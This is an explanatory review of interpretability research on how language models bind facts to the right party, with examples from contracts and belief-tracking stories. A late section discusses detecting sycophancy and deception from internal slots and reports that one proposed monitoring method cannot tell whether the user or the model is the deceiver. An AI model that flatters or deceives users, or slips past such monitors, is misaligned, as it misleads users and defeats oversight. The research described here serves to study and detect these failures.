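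Zhou also measured how the vector changes when a question switches from, say, the first of four facts to the second. Adding the average change to questions about new lists, with new names and foods, redirected the answer to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Random changes almost never did. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the rates fell to 45%, 42% and 14%. Order of mention therefore affects answers less in ordinary prose than in lists, at least through this one edit. Models can also find the answer in other ways, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes positional lookup from what it calls lexical and reflexive lookup.

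In lists of up to eight facts, the vectors for later facts were closer together, and Zhou's edit worked less reliably on a fact the closer its vector was to its nearest neighbour. This is expected given Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse nearby tags.

A single number per party is also not enough for a passage like the one about the van, where Vega both lent the van and must insure it. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each person or object had several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B they found one direction for the order of the entities and another for the order of the relations, which together form a rough grid with one cell for each pairing of entity and relation. When they moved an attribute's vector out of its cell, the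 model became less likely to give that attribute as the answer.

*Slot Machines* (2026), which studies how one token can hold facts about two entities, notes a similar effect in Feng and Steinhardt's results. The tag on "food" differs in part between "Alice prepares food" and "Alice consumes food", so it depends on the verb as well as on Alice.

Relations with similar meanings were also close together in the grid. A model might therefore confuse a party's duty to repair a van with its duty to maintain it more easily than with its duty to insure it, although Dai and colleagues did not test duties. The grid's position varied with the kind of text, so they had to shift the vectors before they could use a grid learned from one kind to decode another. Feng and Steinhardt transferred only the differences between tags, so their results are compatible with this if the shift is about the same for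 every cell.

### How models learn to bind

A model has to develop these tags during training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) followed this process in a small model with 37.8 million parameters. Each training program had 17 lines, including assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line was a query for the value of one variable. To find the value of z, the model had to trace it back through q and b to 8 and ignore other chains of assignments.

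The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer was a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began giving the number on the first or second line, which often worked because long chains tended to start there. Much later, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9%.

In the fully trained model, attention heads copied the number from one line of the chain to the next. Numbers and variable names occupied separate parts of the residual stream, which Wu and colleagues compare to addressable memory. Swapping only the part that held numbers changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part that held names did so in 87%.

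The model also kept its first shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still copied the number directly to the end, and the general method took over only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. A highly accurate model can therefore have more than one way of binding. If larger models keep similar shortcuts, they might make errors in unusual documents where the general method fails to override those shortcuts.

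Whether a model learns to use tags depends on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens instead of words. They exchanged the tags and counted how often the answer changed to the other entity's attribute. The answer changed 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, and nearly always with larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token had served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. A network without attention heads also reached 100%, so in this simple task varied data mattered more than the transformer design.

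Larger models seem to develop markers for order before they can answer reliably. Zhou examined versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training. After 5 billion tokens, the vector following a question mostly reflected the name in the question. By 42 billion, it reflected the order of the facts, but the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

Most models that people use are fine-tuned after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on questions about seven boxes, where guessing would be right 14% of the time. Llama-7B got 66% right, and a version fine-tuned on conversations got 67%. The two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although their extra training had nothing to do with boxes.

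Prakash and colleagues traced Llama-7B's answers to 72 attention heads. Some heads work out the position of the correct object, and others pass that position to the end of the text. A last group there uses the position to retrieve the object. With all other heads disabled, the model still answered 66% correctly. Versions of the model trained on arithmetic scored 72% to 73% with only the same 72 heads, nearly nine-tenths of their full accuracy.

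To find out what had improved, researchers ran the same questions through Llama-7B and a version trained further on arithmetic, then copied the output of the fetching heads from the arithmetic version into Llama-7B. This alone raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic version's level. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably. The extra training had therefore mostly strengthened an existing mechanism, though it also led more heads to do the same jobs.

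If that holds generally, findings from base models should carry over to the assistants built on them. But Prakash and colleagues tested only one family of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the 2026 experiments on tags and order used open models of at most 32 billion parameters rather than the leading commercial systems.

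## How a model looks up the bound party, and why those in the middle get confused

A binding is useful only if the model can retrieve it to answer a question. Feng and Steinhardt tested two or three pairs, and Dai and colleagues used seven boxes, but a lawsuit or a loan agreement can involve twenty parties. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested lists of up to 20 entries. They found that finding an entry by its order of mention works well in short lists but becomes unreliable in the middle of long ones, where models rely on two other methods.

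### Three ways to find an answer

Take "Vega must insure the van, and Ortiz must repair it", followed by a question about what Ortiz must do. The model could find the answer in any of these ways:

- The positional mechanism uses the place in the list. Ortiz is in the second clause, so the answer is the duty in the second clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the paired word. The answer is the duty stored together with the name "Ortiz".
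- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer, in this case the word "repair".

The pointer seems redundant until someone asks the question the other way round: who must repair the van? The answer, "Ortiz", now comes before its paired word, "repair". Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so the vector at "Ortiz" cannot contain "repair", and a search for a name stored with "repair" would find nothing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model gets around this in three steps:

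1. It copies a pointer to "Ortiz" forward to "repair".
2. When the question mentions "repair", the model picks up the pointer from the earlier "repair".
3. It passes the pointer to the last token of the prompt, follows it back to "Ortiz" and retrieves the name.

They tested this by blocking attention between tokens. When the answer came first in its group, blocking attention from the word in the question to the same word in the list and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later in its group, accuracy was still 90% with attention blocked from the word in the question to every entity in the list, at every layer. The model can start a lexical search from a name in the question alone, but it has to get a pointer from the list.

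### Making the mechanisms disagree

In an ordinary question, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of lists that use the same words in different combinations:

| Place | Original list | Altered list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
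| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the altered list and saved the vector at the last token, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. They then put this vector into a run on the original list. The vector contains whatever the model was going to use to find out what Ann loves, and each mechanism predicts a different result:

| What the model uses from the vector | Where it leads in the original list | Answer |
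|---|---|---|
| The second place | Joe's entry | jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ann's entry | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | Tim's entry, as before | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already held the answer. To test this, the researchers made Ann love cod in the altered list and left cod out of the original one. The model did not answer "cod", which is consistent with the vector holding a pointer that had nothing to point to. When they made the same replacement one layer later, the model answered "cod", because by then it had retrieved the word.

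### Errors land on the neighbours

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two of the ten tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians and their instruments. Two of the smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, did all ten.

With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, position explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour. There, the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item.

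The answers that matched none of the predictions clustered around the position that the copied vector indicated, becoming rarer with distance from it. When the researchers removed the word that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed, the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered in the same way. Position therefore gives only a rough location for a party in the middle of a long list, and the model needs the lexical and reflexive signals to identify the right one.

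A probe could easily identify the first and last places in a list from the model's vectors, but the vectors for places in the middle overlapped, and more so in longer lists. This overlap should make the middle places easy to confuse, just as nearby tags are.

To test whether the extra text in longer lists caused the effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they were as long as a list of 20. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of entities mattered more than the number of words. The pattern also held when they varied the phrasing of each entry, for example by writing that an object "ended up in" a box.

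*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tested the positional account separately on Gemma-2-2B, with ten groups. The account predicted the model's behaviour well for the first three groups and the last, but much less well for the six in between.

Similar blurring occurs when a passage describes something being removed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when an object was removed from one box, Gemma models also became less likely to name the objects in other boxes, depending on their position. The effect mostly disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples, so the amount of blurring can depend on the prompt as well as the model.

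### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each group i in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and the w terms are their strengths. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of groups near i_P. The term 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism indicates and 0 for all others, and the reflexive term works the same way. Raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results turns the scores into probabilities.

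The width of the bell curve depends on the place in a list of n groups:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The researchers estimated α, β, γ and the strengths from the model's behaviour. The fitted curve was narrow at the start, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of a wide curve. Seven companies each have one duty, and the question is about company 4. The positional strength is 10, and the reflexive term is left out. The last column adds a stray lexical signal of strength 1 that wrongly indicates company 5, as might happen if companies 4 and 5 had similar names.

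| Company | Narrow curve (σ = 0.5) | Wide curve (σ = 2) | Wide curve and stray signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 11% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 20% | 15% |
| 4 (correct) | 99.7% | 25% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 11% | 8% |
| 7 | under 0.1% | 6% | 5% |

With the wide curve alone, company 4 is still the most likely answer, but its two neighbours together are more likely than it is. Adding the stray signal makes company 5 the most likely answer. With the narrow curve, the same stray signal would have left company 4 at 99.5%. A correct lexical signal of strength 4 would raise company 4 to 95% even with the wide curve.

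In practice, the signals usually agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal and one of the others point to the same entity, the model consistently answered with that entity. A blurred positional signal should therefore cause errors mainly when the other signals are weak or point to the wrong entity.

To fit the formula, they made 150 replacements for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20. They then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on combinations they had held back. On their measure, 1 means that two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 that they do not overlap at all. These are the average scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

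| Account | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with position limited to a single place | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| Position only, limited to a single place | 0.44 |

The last row shows the view that earlier research had supported with short lists. It scores below a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group and is badly wrong whenever the model answers with another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the combined account scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same task, while position alone did about as well as a uniform guess. These figures measure how well the formula predicts a model whose signals the researchers have made to conflict, not how often the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

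### Facts lost in the middle of long texts

Real documents have other text between the parties. Gur-Arieh and colleagues imitated this when they tested Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task. They put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, about 10,000 tokens in all, using phrases such as "this is a known fact" that introduce nothing the model has to track.

The mixture of mechanisms hardly changed as the text grew to ten times its original length. Beyond that, the lexical mechanism weakened and position had slightly more influence, even though it was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first entry, but more remained for the second half.

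The researchers suggest that this could explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use facts from the beginning and end of a long text better than facts from the middle. *The Position Curse* (2026) notes that the study that named the effect asked models to find information by its content, not by its place in a list. That fits the proposed explanation, because a model that can no longer find a fact by its content would have to rely on a blurred position. But the padding test measured which signals controlled the answer in one small model, and did not show that those signals caused errors in long documents.

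Other explanations start from the transformer's design. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the same U-shaped pattern for an untrained model. Every later token can attend to the first tokens at every layer, so their influence accumulates. The last token has a direct route to the output through its own residual stream. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also include the model's position encoding and again get broad profiles that are often U-shaped.

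These theories predict how much influence a token has, regardless of its content. They do not by themselves explain why wrong answers cluster around the right one, or why adding parties hurts more than adding the same amount of filler. The explanations are compatible, since the model's design could weaken the influence of tokens in the middle of a text from the start, while the lookup mechanisms determine which wrong party the model names.

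### Newer designs rely less on position

All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE lets attention heads take into account how far apart two tokens are. Many newer models are hybrids that treat position differently from layer to layer. In some, the layers with RoPE read only nearby text, and the layers that read the whole text have no position encoding.

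*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) ran the same replacement test on 22 open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that use RoPE throughout, but in all nine hybrids either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was more common. Among answers that matched one of the three, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Many answers matched none of them, including 43% in the smallest Qwen3, so the three mechanisms are not a complete description.

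These models also differ in size and training data. For a fairer comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used small models (665 million parameters) that differed only in how they handle attention and position. When they limited RoPE to the layers that read only nearby text, a probe's accuracy at identifying an entry's place in a list of 20 fell from 95% to 83%. A probe for the word paired with the entry stayed at about 99% accuracy. Making some layers read only nearby text while keeping RoPE in every layer had a much smaller effect.

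They then hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a key made of four random words, and asked for the number that went with one key. The more words the four keys shared, the harder they were to tell apart:

| Words shared by all four keys | RoPE in every layer | RoPE only in layers that read nearby text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 88% |
| 1 | 91% | 73% |
| 2 | 85% | 57% |
| 3 | 71% | 53% |

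Guessing among the four numbers would give 25%. The texts were about 16,000 tokens long. In versions of the models trained for texts twice that length, 82% to 94% of the hybrid's wrong answers were numbers from another key, which makes them binding errors. The hybrid did far better when the task was to return every number stored under one key, scoring 81% against 35%.

Newer designs may therefore confuse neighbouring parties less often but similarly named ones more often, such as two subsidiaries that share most of a company name. This is an extrapolation from results on small models and random words. Makers of the leading commercial models do not generally publish this part of their design, so it is hard to know which kind of error to expect from those models.

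### How a model tracks what each party believes

Parties can also differ in what they know. Vega may think Ortiz has the van when Lund is driving it. A model that summarises their dispute has to bind each belief to the party who holds it and keep it separate from what happened.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies this with short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other has done. Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer, and the correct answer to a question about what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

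Researchers found that the models use a mechanism they call a lookback. While processing the text, the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as a character's place in the order of mention. One copy, the address, is stored with the information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload.

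To say what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model needs two lookbacks. The binding lookback uses the places of Bob and the bottle to find the place of the right drink, which is first. The answer lookback uses that place to fetch the word "beer". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, these steps happen in order:

| Layers | Token | What its vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" | Each word's place in the order of its kind |
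| 33–38 | "beer" | The places of Bob and the bottle, and the place of the drink |
| 34–52 | The last token of the prompt | The place of the right drink |
| After 56 | The last token of the prompt | The word "beer" |

The clearest evidence comes from replacing the vector at the last token. Suppose the first drink in a story is beer and the second is coffee, and the question is about Carla, whose cup holds the coffee. In another story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When the researchers copied the last token's vector from that story into the original at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". This is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it, because the copied vector encodes "first drink", which is beer in the original story. When they copied the vector after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

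Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes what Bob should believe about the cup from "unknown" to coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a marker at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses that marker at the question's tokens to fetch information about Carla. Replacing only the vectors at that sentence changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those in the question changed it only after layer 31. Between those two ranges, the researchers had to replace both, as expected if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other. The fetched information is probably Carla's place in the order, but this is less certain.

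Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly when the characters could not see each other and 92% when the story stated who could see whom. The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also did well. Many other models did not. Gemma-3-27B, for example, scored 53% and 39% in the same two conditions. The experiments used only stories that the models had answered correctly, so they explain how the lookup works more than how it fails. With three characters, the two Llama models and Qwen did well when nobody could see anyone else, but none was consistently right when the characters could see each other.

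A model does not need this kind of lookback when the text states the belief outright. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" with stories in which the model had to infer the belief from what Anna had seen. In open models of about 7 billion parameters, changing whom the character had seen changed the answer in 99% of the stories that required an inference, but made almost no difference when the text stated the belief.

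They also found the part of the model's vector that holds the colour, and it does not record whether the colour is a belief or a fact. Replacing that part changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. A separate signal at the end of the question determines whether the model reports the belief or the fact. A model could therefore bind the right belief to Vega and still present it as what happened, if that signal was wrong.

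The model also seems to go back to the text for a binding instead of keeping a copy ready. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, researchers gave two objects different colours and tried to read the colours from the vector at one object. Its own colours were only slightly easier to read than the other object's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. To answer correctly late in a document, the model therefore needs a lookup that still works across all the text in between.

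Language models seem to answer belief questions with general lookup mechanisms, not a special system for reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories in which something moves while a character isn't looking. One set of attention heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signals that the character's belief no longer matches the world. Another set, mostly in layers 36 to 46, fetches the old or the new location.

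Largely the same heads did this when the story was about an out-of-date photograph, or when Python code copied a list before changing it. The researchers also used the signal from the photograph stories to push the model towards the other answer in the belief stories. It worked about as well as the signal from the belief stories themselves.

Models that succeed on simple stories can still fail on others. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sclar and others, who searched for story structures that are hard for models by combining characters' actions: entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right.

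## Two parties' facts held at the same point in a text

When a model reads about one person, the vectors it builds can also hold facts about someone described earlier, because attention heads copy information forward from earlier tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied these copies in *Slot Machines* and found that a single token can carry a trait of the person being described and a trait of the person described just before. The model uses the earlier person's trait for some kinds of question but not for others.

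### A probe that reads two people at once

Bogdan and Lindsey worked mainly with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each containing a few sentences about each of eight characters. One character, for instance, replays conversations hours after they end. The probe had to identify each character's trait from the model's vectors at the full stops.

An ordinary probe has one classifier and gives one answer per vector. If the vector at the end of Bob's description holds both Bob's trait and that of Alice, who was described before him, the classifier can output only one of them. The multi-slot probe applies several classifiers, called slots, to the same vector. During training it learns which slot to use for each combination of full stop and character, so the researchers do not have to decide in advance what each slot is for.

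One slot, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity slot, came to read the trait of the character the text was describing. Another, the prior-entity slot, came to read the trait of the previous character. Their weights correlated at only 0.11, so the direction for "this character is tall" is largely unrelated to the direction for "the previous character was tall". The same vector can therefore hold both traits without blending them.

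This is how accuracy rose with the number of slots, averaged over all full stops and characters:

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |

The scores look low because the average includes characters from much earlier in the text. With eight characters and four full stops for each, there are 144 pairs of a full stop and a character mentioned by that point. The current character accounts for 32 of them, or 22%, and the previous character for another 28, or 19%. A probe that perfectly read only the current character's facts would score at least 22%, and one that also perfectly read the previous character's would score at least 42%. The measured scores of 30% and 47% are close to what one would expect if most of the readable information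 concerned these two characters.

A third slot helped mainly because the first character in the list stayed readable throughout. To check that the slots themselves were not producing this pattern, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate classifier for every combination. The pattern was much the same. Accuracy was high for the current character, somewhat lower for the previous one, and fell rapidly for earlier characters, except the first.

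### When the model uses the earlier person's trait

Bogdan and Lindsey then ran four tests to find out what the model does with the earlier person's trait. These used short lists of six characters with one-word traits. In the first test, the model had to say who came after Alice. The researchers also made an altered list in which Alice and Carol had changed places:

| Place | Original list | Altered list |
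|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zed, strong | Zed, strong |
| 2 | Alice, tall | Carol, funny |
| 3 | Bob, cool | Bob, cool |
| 4 | Carol, funny | Alice, tall |
| 5 | David, brave | David, brave |
| 6 | Elaine, organised | Elaine, organised |
| Who came after Alice? | Bob | David |

Bob and David have the same places and traits in both lists, and only the character before each of them differs. When the researchers copied the vectors for Bob's and David's sentences from the altered list into the original, the model's answer shifted from Bob towards David, so the model must have been using the information those vectors held about the previous character.

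Attention heads use keys to choose a token and then copy that token's values. Replacing the keys had a larger effect than replacing the values, which suggests that the model attends to a token marked as following Alice and reads the name there.

The second test asked whether any two neighbours had opposite traits. None did, and the researchers tried to make the model report a conflict. They used 1,000 other lists to estimate a direction for each trait of a previous character, because vectors copied from a list with a conflict might already contain the conclusion. At the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they then removed the direction for a tall previous character and added the one for an uncool previous character.

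The edit made the model more likely to report a conflict, and reversing it made the model less likely to do so. The edit worked only at the input to the model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, and not in the keys and values that attention heads read. The model therefore seems to compare Alice with Bob at Bob's tokens, using the two traits it holds there.

In the third test, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was funny in the original list and tall in the altered one. Copying the vectors from Alice's sentence made the model more likely to say yes. Copying those from Bob's sentence had almost no effect, even though a probe could read Alice's trait there.

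The fourth test asked for the name of the tall character. The researchers swapped Alice's and Carol's traits in the altered list and again copied vectors across. The answer changed when they replaced the vectors for Alice and Carol, but not when they replaced the vectors for the characters after them.

So the model used the prior-entity slot to work out how two neighbouring entities were related, but not to look up a fact about one of them. Editing the slot also did not affect the result when the model had to recite the whole list. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to blindsight, in which people react to things they say they cannot see, but warn that the comparison risks treating the model too much like a person.

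The copy may be unnecessary when the model can go back to Alice's own tokens. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) found something similar in texts where the contents of boxes change. The model retrieved the object directly from where it originally appeared, while information about the boxes passed through several tokens in between.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* also separates two uses of the same information, mainly in the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. The prompts stated an object's colour and a rule for assigning objects to recipients by colour. The model used different parts of its vectors to report the colour and to apply the rule, so researchers could change its conclusion about the recipient separately from the colour it reported.

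The four tests are mildly reassuring for documents with several parties. If a trace of Vega's duty remains at Ortiz's tokens, it should not by itself lead the model to assign that duty to Ortiz when asked directly who has it. Errors in the copy could have more effect on questions about how neighbouring parties' duties relate, such as whether they conflict. Both points are inferences from tests on lists of one-word traits. The tests also show that a probe can find a correct fact in a vector that the model does not use for its answer, which matters for detecting errors.

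### Who is speaking

Bogdan and Lindsey had a user and an assistant take turns describing eight characters in a conversation, then trained a five-slot probe on the result. The current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again. Another slot held earlier characters that the same speaker had described, and another held the first character and some that the other speaker had described.

Characters described by the user stayed readable slightly longer than those described by the assistant. Training a model to respond to the user could have caused this, since an assistant's reply should depend more on the user's message than the reverse. The extra slots varied between model families, and the clean arrangement did not hold when a speaker described several characters in one turn.

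In another version, the assistant described itself in one turn and the user described themselves in the next. The probe read both speakers' traits with the same slots it used for other characters, at the same points and about as accurately. This suggests that the model has no dedicated place for facts about itself. If it had one, the probe should have needed a different slot for the assistant's trait. Bogdan and Lindsey also found no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct.

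Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions in a similar way, with one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. It uses the same two sets whichever speaker is the assistant, and also when both are ordinary characters.

A model can still mark which messages are its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found such a marker, called a self-index, in some chat models but not in twelve others. When researchers added the marker to a user's message, the models treated that message as their own. This is compatible with Bogdan and Lindsey's result, because a model can track who wrote a message without having a separate place for facts about the writer.

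### A conjecture about sycophancy and deception

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that slots could also matter for deception and for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. To deceive a user, a model may have to represent what is true, what the user believes and what the user is meant to believe. If it keeps these in separate slots, researchers might be able to detect when its answer departs from what it represents as true. A trace of the user's opinion in the assistant's supposedly independent reasoning could also be a sign of covert sycophancy, if the trace affected the answer.

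This is a conjecture, and none of their experiments involved a model that flattered or deceived anyone. Steele and colleagues, however, found evidence for a different arrangement, in which beliefs and facts share the same storage and a separate signal chooses between them. In the small models that *One mechanism for many mental spaces* examined, the same mechanism also handles what a painting shows and what was true in the past. If larger models handle their own and the user's beliefs this way, a detector would have to read that signal as well as the stored values.

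A detector would also have to tell who is deceiving whom, because a sentence about a model planning to deceive a user can use the same words as one about the user planning to deceive the model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a proposed monitoring method that reads only a small part of the residual stream, one that researchers can translate into words. They tested it on Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, using simpler sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse.

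At the end of a sentence, a probe on the full residual stream correctly identified the actor in 98% to 99% of cases. A probe on the translatable part was correct in 57% to 59%, no better than a probe on a random part of the same size. A monitor that relied on the translatable part could list "deceive", "user" and "model" without showing whether the user or the model was the deceiver.

The probe scored high on the full stream without learning a general code for the person who acts. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The translatable part affects answers in at least one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, where removing that part's ten most active directions at the person's own token cut correct answers about roles from 99% to 74%.

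### Two subjects, one object

In the lists, each character's trait has its own token that the model can return to. Bogdan and Lindsey then wrote sentences in which two facts must share a token: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Linguists call this construction right node raising. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives another example, in which Bob has, but Albert has not, a certain strategy.

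The word "food" is the object of both verbs and comes after both subjects, so it is the obvious place to record both facts.

Feng and Steinhardt's account shows why this could be hard. A model can add a tag to a fact because each token has its own vector, but here one vector has to hold two subjects and two verbs. Plain sums at "food" and "drinks" would each contain Alice, Bob, "prepares" and "consumes", with nothing to indicate which person goes with which verb.

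The researchers made 100 such pairs of sentences and asked four questions about each, for 400 prompts in all. They wrote the start of each answer, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", and the model had to supply the object as its next token, with no chance to reason first.

Guessing between the two objects gives 50%, but even 75% does not show that a model has stored both facts. Suppose it keeps only the nearer subject and verb at each object, so that it knows that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks, and guesses the rest:

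| Question | Stored? | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What does Bob consume? | Yes | 100% |
| What does Alice consume? | Yes | 100% |
| What does Alice prepare? | No | 50% |
| What does Bob prepare? | No | 50% |
| Average | | 75% |

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, succeeded most consistently. The scores exclude answers that were neither of the two objects, which made up as much as 21% of a model's answers.

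Within each family, the stronger model always did better. For example, Opus 4.5 outperformed Sonnet 4.5. By extrapolation, models released since may make fewer of these errors. The test covers only models whose providers let the researchers write the start of an answer.

Two controls suggest that sharing a token causes the difficulty. In the separated version, every fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food", and most models were almost perfect. The flipped version put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", and models did much better on it than on the original. It still had two subjects and one object, but the model could record one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

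The controls do not show which explanation is right. Sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" are also rarer than either alternative, so models may have had less practice with them. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking inside the models at the word "food", which this test did not do.

How the best models succeed is also unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey offer three possibilities:

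- The model stores each pair as a unit, with one direction for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes".
- It puts each pair in its own slot, so that "Alice" and "prepares" belong together because they share a slot.
- It spreads the facts over neighbouring tokens, with one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

Storing pairs as units would solve the problem with the plain sum, because "food" would hold "Alice prepares" plus "Bob consumes", while "drinks" would hold "Bob prepares" plus "Alice consumes". But this would require a great many codes if every pair had its own, unrelated to the others. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that such codes would also fail to capture how the combinations are related. Smolensky's multiplication avoids both problems by building each pair from reusable parts. Feng and Steinhardt's finding that tags depend partly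 on the verb hints that models could do something similar.

A model that reasons before answering can avoid this problem more easily by rewriting the sentence as "Alice prepares food" and "Bob consumes food", which gives each fact its own token.

### What this could mean for contracts

Contracts often use the same construction. A clause about two vehicles might read:

> Vega shall insure, and Ortiz shall repair, the van. Ortiz shall insure, and Vega shall repair, the trailer.

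A drafter could give each duty its own sentence instead:

> Vega shall insure the van. Ortiz shall repair the van. Ortiz shall insure the trailer. Vega shall repair the trailer.

The two versions impose the same duties. If the results for food and drinks carry over, a model that answers without reasoning should make fewer errors on the second version. Putting the object first, as in "The van shall be insured by Vega and repaired by Ortiz", should help too.

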